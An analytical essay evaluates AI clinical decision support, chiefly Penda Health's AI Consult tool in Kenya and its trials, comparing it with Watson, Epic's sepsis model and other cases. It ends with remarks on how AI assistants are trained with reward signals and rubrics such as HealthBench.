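Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its first language-model assistant, like the tools in Haifa and Los Angeles, relied on clinicians choosing to read its output. Often they didn't, or they read it and changed nothing. Penda rebuilt the assistant to review each visit in the background and interrupt only for serious problems.

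Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a one-year internship. An officer may see five or six patients an hour. The patients can have almost any complaint, and the officer often has no specialist to ask. A program therefore has more gaps in knowledge to fill at Penda than at Jupiter Medical Center, where the oncologists already knew most of what Watson told them.

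### Rules, then a button

Penda's first decision support, in 2019 and 2020, was a set of decision trees that gave reminders for some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that within a year Penda's adherence to national guidelines rose from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the time, so the decision trees can't account for the whole rise. They also gave no help with complaints they didn't cover.

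AI Consult followed in February 2024. The officer clicked a button in the electronic health record and chose a type of feedback, and an OpenAI model commented on the visit so far. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Korom and colleagues reported use of about 60%, perhaps because they counted a later period. By September, seven clinics had passed 60%, and others were still near 40%.

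Officers preferred short answers. The one-paragraph option, which Penda had added after early complaints about length, accounted for 61% of requests, compared with 15% for the detailed version. Some officers told Obong'o and colleagues in interviews that they used the tool only for complex or unclear cases. This saves time, but an officer who is confident in a wrong decision won't use the tool to check it.

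Officers often opened the tool without changing their plans. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had requested the detailed version. The physicians judged 86% of the answers helpful, yet officers changed nothing in 62% of the visits. In 362 visits, officers kept to a potentially harmful plan despite useful advice. Yet 99.5% of officers' ratings of the tool were a thumbs-up, so these ratings were a poor guide to whether the advice had any effect.

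The same review found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, or 7.8%. Officers adopted 58% of the harmful advice, at least in part, but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Part of this gap may reflect inertia. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer "adopts" that kind of advice by leaving the note alone, but has to change the note to adopt good advice.

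Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 cases and found nothing unsafe. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two sets of reviewers almost certainly applied different standards.

### Deciding when to interrupt

The second version, introduced in January 2025, needs no click. It sends the notes to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, at set points in the visit and returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can still keep her plan after a red pop-up.

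Korom and colleagues describe how Penda settled the details, starting with when to run the check. Penda considered running it when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then she had usually explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Checking too early would flag things as missing that she was about to type. Penda chose to run the check when she left a field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications. At first, acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, which set off another check of a half-written note and sometimes another red alert.

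The three colours also came from testing. An early design had only red pop-ups, so the tool could not flag a moderate problem without stopping the visit. It also showed nothing when all was well, so officers waited in case an alert was coming, until the green tick let them know they could carry on.

Hospitals can raise or lower the numerical threshold in Epic's sepsis model, whereas AI Consult's threshold is a set of written instructions, with examples of notes that deserve red, yellow or green. Penda used these examples to make missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, a reason for a red alert. It argued that a clinical officer can't sensibly choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which an alert depended on a recorded heart rate. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer,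 thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. The program gave a yellow alert for his raised heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She did, and heard a murmur that led to a diagnosis of congenital heart disease.

Penda set a more lenient threshold for incomplete histories as a compromise with the officers, not because it judged the missing details medically unimportant. In early tests, the program raised red alerts for details that were reasonable to ask about, but avoiding those alerts would have required officers to change their note-taking too drastically. In the later study, physicians found key details missing from the history in 69% of visits by officers without the tool, so a strict rule might have caused many interruptions.

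Other faults appeared only in the clinics. Staff who shadowed officers found that answers arrived too late because the system slowed down when many clinics used it at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. After feedback from officers, Penda also stopped the program from requesting tests that the clinics didn't have. Penda changed its officers' habits too. Some had been writing their notes after the patient left for the pharmacy, when a warning about a prescription was of little use, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

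### The 2025 study

Penda and OpenAI tested the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the officers at each of 15 clinics access to it. For the others, the program ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. According to its summary, the study covered 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main period, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than officers without it. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors occurred in about 49% and 57%.

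The first month, which Penda called the induction period, went less well. The table shows the reduction in errors for each period, and the results when two OpenAI models, rather than physicians, graded the notes.

| Type of error | First month, physicians | Main period, physicians | Main period, GPT-4.1 | Main period, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
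| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

During the first month, officers had training but little encouragement to act on the alerts. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. At first the share was 35–40% among officers both with and without the tool, so showing them the alerts made almost no difference. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually and told each one how her rate compared with her peers'. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Korom and colleagues credit this campaign, but the software had also become faster and its alerts better during the first month, so the study can't separate the effects of the campaign from those of the software changes.

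An infant with low oxygen died after a visit early in the induction period. The program had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts were not reliably visible then, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Still, all 36 officers who answered a survey said the tool improved their care, and its Net Promoter Score was 78, compared with −22 for Epic's summaries at UCLA. But 37% of officers with the tool didn't reply.

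### Why the models saw a larger effect

The model graders' ratings showed much larger improvements in treatment and history-taking than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as an explanation: a measure tends to become less reliable once people work towards it. Officers had received weeks of criticism from GPT-4o on their notes, so they may have come to write notes that related models rate highly. The large difference for history-taking is consistent with this, because an officer can improve a written history just by typing more.

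The physicians' ratings may also have been noisy. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. If raters mark some good notes as errors and pass some bad ones, the two groups look more alike than they are, and a more consistent grader would find a larger difference. The models agreed with physicians slightly more often than physicians agreed with one another. A grader from a different company might help distinguish the explanations, though language models from different companies may well score similar notes highly.

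OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it, and made the tool's model and the graders, so the physicians' smaller estimates are safer to use.

It was unclear whether patients benefited. In calls about a week later, 3.8% of patients seen with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about two in five patients answered. The calls also showed that patients' choices can be a poor measure of the quality of their care. Patients who physicians thought had received inappropriate medicine were less likely to go elsewhere for more care (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicine (12.3%). Presumably some patients went elsewhere because they wanted a drug they didn't need.

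### The 2026 trial

A more independent trial began four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research, and two authors hold stock options in Penda. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its conditions were closer to ordinary practice than those in the coached period of the 2025 study.

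Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses and treatment plans. Officers with the tool had 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 71% higher odds for the treatment plan. The tool cost about four cents per patient. This time the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm, including death, from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 to check for these outcomes. In the final analysis, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After statistical adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55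 to 1.08). The result is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

Two reports of the same trial could give readers opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates, which were slightly worse with the tool, while Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. Both said the difference was not statistically significant.

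### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and between officers. In the 2025 study, Penda had divided the officers within each clinic, but in the trial the two groups drew different shares of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool and 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If clinics like Zimmerman have more treatment failures whatever the officers do, the raw totals make the tool look worse than it is.

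An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 failures in 800 (3%) | 8 failures in 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 failure in 200 (0.5%) | 8 failures in 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 failures in 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 failures in 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients are at the clinic where failures are common. Something similar probably happened in the trial, where the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. Those estimates fit this explanation, but they aren't 14 independent successes, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's result towards the average.

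The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison and the one the researchers had planned to use. It is also fragile, because 196 failures among 103 officers, about two each, is little information for estimating how officers and clinics differ.

### Better decisions, similar outcomes

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions have that large an effect, and a checker whose advice officers can ignore was unlikely to. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 27,000 patients to distinguish an odds ratio of 0.77 from chance, or about 40,000 with the trial's allowance for patients who share an officer. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The paper gives a similar figure, over 100,000, for rarer events such as hospital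 admission and death.

A large improvement in the two weeks after a visit is unlikely, though not ruled out, and a modest one remains quite possible. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If that estimate is right, the tool would prevent 2,000 failures a year across Penda's 400,000 visits, which would be well worth four cents a patient.

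Better decisions might not show up in this outcome. Many patients in primary care have colds and stomach upsets that get better even after a poor decision. Others have high blood pressure, where the harm from a missed diagnosis may take years to appear. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same clinics and could pick up habits from one another.

The decisions may also have improved less than the ratings suggest. The record let officers copy the program's suggestions into their notes, so the physicians may sometimes have been rating GPT-4o's wording highly. More specific measures showed little change. Among patients with a high fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, and officers with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure. These groups were small, so the results don't rule out an improvement. Spending on antibiotics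 did fall by about 15 cents per patient, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

### A thousand red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31, and clearly so in 11. This is a far better record than that of Epic's sepsis warnings, most of which were false alarms.

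Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in only 284 cases. Even if they considered every refusal unjustified, there were at least 484 cases in which an officer followed some or all of the advice and still made a choice they considered unjustified. In most of these, the officer probably followed part of some good advice and left out something important. Officers who were made to look at an alert still often did not act on all of it.

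But the physicians may have been too generous to the program. They saw its advice and judged whether it was appropriate, a standard that most sensible-sounding suggestions meet. In the 2025 study, raters who saw only the officer's notes found a diagnostic error in just 46% of visits where the program's final signal about the diagnosis was red. Some of the officers who dismissed those alerts may have been right. Njeri said the recommendations were helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong.

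Reviewing red alerts also can't reveal what the program missed. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose last treatment signal was red, 54% of those that ended on yellow and 34% of those that ended on green. The colours did help distinguish visits with treatment errors, but an officer who takes a green tick as approval, and not just as a sign that she can carry on, could be falsely reassured. The colours didn't help identify errors in investigations, which physicians found in about 30% of visits whichever colour appeared.

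### Better practice or better notes?

During the 2025 study, the share of visits with a red alert on the program's first check of any part of the note fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers had learned from earlier alerts to avoid mistakes. But the program reads only what officers type, so they could also have avoided red alerts by learning which phrases it checked for.

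Something about having the tool caused the fall. The silent checks on the other officers' notes stayed red in 45–50% of visits, so a change in the program or a healthier group of patients can't explain it.

The results for treatment are the best evidence that officers learned better practice. First-time red alerts about treatment fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. Officers can't easily avoid these alerts by writing more, because removing an unnecessary antibiotic from the prescription changes what the patient takes home. The physicians, who had no connection with the program's alerts, also found fewer treatment errors. On their scale, failing to record advice to the patient lowered the score by a point but didn't count as an error, so longer notes alone would not have produced the improvement.

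A fuller note can make the same prescription look better. Suppose a clinical officer prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat. If she writes only "sore throat", AI Consult may flag the prescription and a physician reading the note may object to it. If she adds that she saw pus on the tonsils, the prescription looks reasonable. The note doesn't show whether she looked more carefully because she expected an alert or had learned that mentioning pus prevents one.

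Several findings suggest that some of the change was in how officers wrote their notes. Notes by officers with the tool grew from about 500 to 600 characters, although the other officers' notes also grew, from about 400 to 490. Errors in history-taking, which are the easiest to fix by typing more, fell the most. Penda was also ranking officers by how many red alerts they left unresolved, which gave them a reason to write notes that would clear the alerts. Korom and colleagues point out that first-time red alerts fell even for the history alone, but better note-writing would explain that just as well as better questioning of patients.

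Changes in how officers took notes could also explain a drop in first-time red alerts. Penda had coached officers to write during the visit, and the program ran whenever they left a field. An officer who learned to finish her history before clicking elsewhere would get fewer of these alerts without learning any medicine or trying to fool the program.

The fall probably reflects both better practice and better notes. The case for better practice is much stronger for treatment than for history-taking. Penda could test this further by sending actors with rehearsed symptoms to its clinics and comparing what the officers asked and did with what they wrote. It could also switch off the alerts for some experienced users while the silent checks continued. If those officers kept prescribing as well as before, they would have learned something that no longer depended on the program.

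## Training data, misread needs or organisational pressure: which explains the failures

Clinicians at Penda made better decisions after it changed how its assistant delivered advice. The table compares that case with the other six, counting SHAKED and Epic's chart summaries as one.

| System | Training cases and labels | What clinicians needed | Who gained from deployment | How the fault came to light |
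|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | Mostly invented patients; a few New York specialists' preferences | Advice on hard cases that suited local drugs and budgets | IBM, and hospitals that advertised it | Internal slides, studies abroad |
| Oncology Expert Advisor | Real patients; MD Anderson doctors' decisions | Quick, reliable chart summaries; outside doctors' needs unknown | IBM and PwC, paid before any clinical use | University audit |
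| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Real records; billing codes and time of treatment | A warning before they suspected sepsis | Epic, and hospitals judged on sepsis care | Tests by customers |
| Google's eye screening | High-quality real scans; doctors' gradings | Same-day results from ordinary photographs | Google, and patients with readable images | Google's own fieldwork |
| Practice Fusion's pain alert | None; fixed rules shaped by a sponsor | Advice that followed pain guidelines | Practice Fusion and an opioid maker | Criminal investigation |
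| SHAKED and Epic's summaries | Existing language models | Help with the difficult patients or charts | Hospitals and vendors hoping to save time | Usage figures |
| AI Consult | OpenAI models with Penda's instructions | A check that interrupted only for serious problems | Penda, its officers and OpenAI | Usage figures, staff watching officers work |

Training on invented patients can explain at most one of the seven failures, although it is the best-known explanation. The systems at MD Anderson, Epic and Google all used real patients' data. Problems with labels were more widespread, affecting Epic as well as IBM.

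### What one repair would have achieved

One way to test an explanation is to ask whether fixing that fault alone would have led clinicians to use the system and make better decisions with it. The answers below are judgements, and the last column gives the best evidence for them.

| System | Better cases and labels | Better grasp of needs | No organisational pressure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
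| Watson for Oncology | Partly | Partly | Partly | Internal slides, one blinded comparison |
| Oncology Expert Advisor | No | Possibly | No, but cheaper | Audit of purchasing |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Largely | Partly | Unclear | Several validations, one small randomised trial |
| Google's eye screening | Partly | Largely | No sign of it | Field observation by the developer |
| Pain alert | No | No | Yes | The company's admissions |
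| SHAKED and Epic's summaries | No | Probably | No sign of it | Two controlled studies, one randomised |
| AI Consult | No | Largely | No sign of it | Two randomised studies of the second version |

Fixing only Watson's training data or only IBM's understanding of users' needs would not have been enough. Adding national guidelines improved Watson's training labels, but Thai specialists still rejected about a quarter of its recommendations. If IBM had understood users' needs better, it would have focused on the hospitals that most needed advice, like the one in Mongolia that had no oncologists, rather than on specialists who already knew the answers. But doctors at the Mongolian hospital followed nearly everything Watson suggested, so bad labels would have done the most harm in hospitals like that one.

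The evidence from the Epic case is mixed. The second version had a better label and was more accurate at every site tested, which supports the training-data explanation. But Epic also changed the type of model and let hospitals retrain it, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the label. And MetroHealth, the Cleveland hospital that ran a randomised trial, got good results from the first version despite its bad label.

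Slides from the Ohio Hospital Association (2021) describe how MetroHealth formed a committee of emergency doctors, pharmacists and informatics staff, then ran the model in the background to check it before anyone saw an alert. In the trial that followed, each alert flagged the patient's record and messaged the emergency department's pharmacist. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a median time to antibiotics of 2.3 hours with alerts and 3.0 without. Patients had 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the next four weeks with alerts, compared with 22.5 without. The hospital did not give more antibiotics or fluids overall. The differences in deaths and length of stay could have been due to chance, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe.

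Tarabichi contrasted his trial with the Michigan validation, which had tested the model alone. In Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, he said he wanted to know, "Can a physician do better with the presence of a model?" The pharmacist's role may explain why the two studies' results differ. Even when an alert only repeats what a doctor already suspects, it can prompt a pharmacist to get the antibiotics ready. The trial tested the flag and the message together, so it can't show how much the model contributed.

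The evidence in the last column can't be ranked on a single scale, because a randomised trial can show whether a tool helps but seldom why it failed, while evidence of motive comes from emails, contracts and slides. Practice Fusion's admissions are strong evidence of motive because the company had good reason to deny it. Norden's slides are weaker because they give one insider's view. Outsiders would probably never learn of similar pressure at Epic or Google without a leak or a prosecution, so "no sign of it" doesn't mean there was none.

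### Real records with the wrong label

A tool built on plenty of real records also did poorly, which suggests that invented cases were not the main problem. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Health systems used the tool to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

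The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the following year. The data included diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the programme. For other patients above the 55th percentile, their own doctor considered whether to enrol them.

The cost predictions were accurate. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same: $5,147 and $4,995 a year at the median score. But the Black patients were sicker. At the cut-off for automatic entry, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8.

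Both findings can hold because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poverty, distance from care, distrust and discrimination are possible reasons. A model that predicts spending correctly will reproduce this gap and rank a Black patient below a White patient with the same illnesses.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

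The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label between them. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
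| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonable by the usual measures, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. The 26.7% is a better guide to what relabelling can achieve than the simulated 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not known when a model makes its predictions.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced cost as the label with an index combining health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is unusually direct evidence that the label caused the bias. It doesn't show that patients became healthier, which would depend on whether the programme helped those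 it newly enrolled.

Doctors' judgement did little to make up for a bad target in this programme, although Memorial Sloan Kettering had defended Watson as a supplement to such judgement. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the patients predicted to be sickest in each band would have given 26.9%.

A bad label can spoil a system built on millions of genuine records. The choice of label was also partly organisational, because the programmes existed partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice for that purpose, and using it was an industry-wide habit. The buyer's interest in costs displaced the patient's interest in health without anyone having to pay a bribe or ignore a warning.

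### Correcting for famous failures

The seven cases are a poor sample of decision-support systems because they involve well-known companies, lawsuits, leaks or unusually frank researchers. They can't show how often systems fail. They probably also over-represent the causes that make good news stories and under-represent those that few journalists write about, such as reminders that doctors close without reading.

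Reviews of trials give a more representative picture. *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto et al., 2005) reviewed 70 studies and found that the systems significantly improved practice in 68% of trials. Four features predicted success: giving advice automatically as part of the clinician's work, recommending an action as well as assessing the patient, giving the advice when and where the decision is made, and using a computer. Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved practice. If each study counts as one system, slightly under half of the others did.

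A later review that measured the size of the improvements is less encouraging. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials with 1.2 million patients. The share of patients who received the recommended care rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points, which in a typical trial would take it from about 39% to 45%. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, such as whether patients reached a blood-pressure target, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points.

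The reviews conflict less than they seem to. A large trial can find a statistically significant improvement of two points, which would count as a success in the 2005 review and as a small effect in the later one. Kwan and colleagues included only tools that appeared on screen during patient care, in software clinicians already used. Their systems therefore had most of the features that predicted success in 2005. The average effect was still small, which suggests that good delivery may be necessary but is not enough to produce a large improvement.

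Some features were associated with larger effects. Systems that made doctors record a reason for rejecting advice improved care by 4.8 points more than systems that didn't. The improvement was 4.4 points larger when doctors could carry out the advice on the same screen. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* describes a review of 162 trials in which effective systems also tended to require a reason, and to advise patients as well as clinicians. But a quarter of the trials in the 2020 review found improvements of 10 to 62 points, and the researchers could not explain most of the variation. They concluded that achieving a worthwhile improvement was still largely trial and error.

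They did suggest some reasons for the small average. Organisations often choose an alert because it is easy to install, without asking whether it addresses the problem. For example, a pop-up about the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic may not help a doctor whose main worry is that a very sick patient will get worse. An editorial summarised in NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* blames the difficulty of building good tools inside commercial record systems.

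Low use is also normal for these systems. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) found that clinicians used them on 34% of occasions, according to Healthcare Economist's summary. Only 12% of otherwise eligible studies reported use. SHAKED's fall to 30% therefore brought it close to that 34% average. Use was higher where developers had checked that the patient data behind the advice was available and sound, and where they had addressed other barriers to the change they wanted.

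Most trials in these reviews tested simple rules and reminders. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) found nine controlled studies of AI tools in live use with adult patients for *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Most of the tools improved what clinicians did, for instance by helping them give antibiotics sooner or identify more patients with weak hearts. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of those was randomised. In that trial, doctors in Taiwan received a warning when an AI reading of a heart tracing suggested a high risk of death, and 3.6% of their patients died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group.

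Published trials are also biased towards good results, because the hospitals that run them tend to be careful and disappointing results are less likely to be published. Most products have no such trial. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial and three had been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission. The typical system therefore probably improves care slightly when clinicians use it, but they often do not use it.

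### Two systems with better results

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, warns of sepsis, as Epic's model does. It was also trained on real records, from five years at three hospitals. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, after hearing from clinicians, the TREWS developers made the system wait for a sign of organ trouble before alerting anyone. Clinicians then had to enter an evaluation of the alert.

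The sepsis alert system TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026).

The evidence that TREWS saved lives is weaker than the system's reputation suggests. Roy Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 sepsis patients whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. The study compared quick responses with slow ones, not patients with and without TREWS. A patient with textbook sepsis on a well-staffed ward is likely to get a quick confirmation, while a patient with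 a puzzling illness may wait, and may die for reasons that no alert could change. Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that several of the researchers also had financial ties to Bayesian Health, whose sepsis monitor received FDA clearance in May 2026 (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*).

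Mirugwe attributes much of the difference between TREWS and Epic's model to the clinicians who helped design TREWS, but concedes that the two also differ in training data, target, setting and institutional support. With so many differences, the comparison can't isolate one cause. The high response rate still supports the narrower claim that clinicians will answer alerts designed around their work.

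Results from COMPOSER, another sepsis warning system, suggest that clinicians will tolerate a fair number of false alarms. Only about a fifth of its alerts were correct, no better than the second version of Epic's model at most sites, but each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month. Deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two American emergency departments introduced the system, although the study had no concurrent control group. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when nurses responded to the alert by saying they would notify a doctor immediately.

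The strongest success is in breast screening. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden compared radiologists who had AI support with the usual pair of radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026 that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

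Screening mammography avoids several of the problems in the seven cases. The software receives the image without anyone entering data, and a radiologist would read the scan anyway. A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious shadow is cancer, which gives developers a more reliable label than billing records for sepsis or a specialist's preference. The need was also clear because two radiologists were reading every scan. Google's eye screening used similar technology and also had a good label, so its contrast with mammography supports the view that conditions in the clinics, not the model, held it back.

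### How the causes combine

Bad labels and misread needs mostly explain what was wrong with the systems, and organisational pressure mostly explains why nobody fixed them. Sales pressure is not needed to explain why IBM gave Watson a few specialists' preferences as labels. But once the product was on sale, the company had a reason to avoid the rigorous study that could have exposed the labels' weakness.

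Organisational pressure can also have an effect earlier, when developers choose which data to use. A developer in a hurry will be drawn to billing codes and insurance costs because they are already in a database.

Misread needs can hide bad data as well. If doctors open a tool for only a third of their patients, they will notice few of its errors, and the developer may mistake the lack of complaints for quality. A redesign that increases use then exposes more patients to those errors. Through luck or care, Penda had advice that reviewers mostly judged sound by the time it began to interrupt officers.

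Across the seven cases and the reviews, misread needs seem to be the most common reason that decision support achieves little. Bad labels are less common in the seven cases but more dangerous, because clinicians may follow the advice without being able to see the fault. Organisational pressure fully explains only the pain alert, though it helps explain why Watson's problems lasted and why MD Anderson spent so much. There is little evidence that using invented patients did harm by itself. This ranking is tentative because low use is easy to count, while organisational pressure is usually hidden.

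### Was the technology too weak?

Some of these projects may instead have failed mainly because the technology of their day wasn't good enough. The Oncology Expert Advisor fits this explanation best, because it could not reliably extract a patient's treatment history from free-text notes. Language models now read such notes far better, so a team with the same plan and loose management might succeed today. Watson could not explain its choices, partly because of the technology of its time, and Penda could not cover most complaints with decision trees until it replaced them with language models.

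This view explains less in other cases. In the cost experiments, changing only the label changed who got help. The pain alert needed no advanced technology. SHAKED had modern language models and gave advice that experts approved of, yet doctors used it less and less. Taj and colleagues describe a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, even though every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcripts were available had used it.

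GPT-4 dates from 2023, and much stronger models might have produced a larger gain. But average effects changed little during an earlier decade of progress. A 2010 review found typical improvements of under 5 points. By 2020, when most American hospitals had electronic records, a review by the same group found 5.8. Those systems mostly ran on rules, so we can't use the comparison to predict what language models will achieve, but it suggests that hospitals faced obstacles besides weak software.

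## What carries over to training and testing AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT also have to turn what people want into something a computer can score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company does this. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text, and trains it to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, where it answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

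Some reward signals are human ratings, such as a click on a thumbs-up button. Others come from rubrics, which are checklists for judging an answer. A rubric for a question about pain relief might require the right dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) for someone who weighs 50 kilograms. An automated grader can apply the rubric by using a second language model to check which items the answer meets. For code, the grader may run tests instead.

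OpenAI combines signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and fit with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The choice and weighting of these signals make up much of an assistant's specification.

### Few experts as the standard

IBM trained Watson on the preferences of one or two doctors for each type of cancer. According to National Law Review's *HealthBench*, OpenAI drew on 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries for HealthBench, its 2025 test of health conversations. They helped to define the criteria, write the rubrics and check the automated grader. The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations were synthetic and others came from people trying to make models fail.

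We can't tell from the total of 262 how many physicians supported any one criterion. OpenAI also released HealthBench Consensus, a smaller version with 3,671 examples. According to AI News, this version includes a criterion only if most of the physicians who reviewed it agreed that it suited the example. Many criteria in the full test may therefore reflect one physician's opinion.

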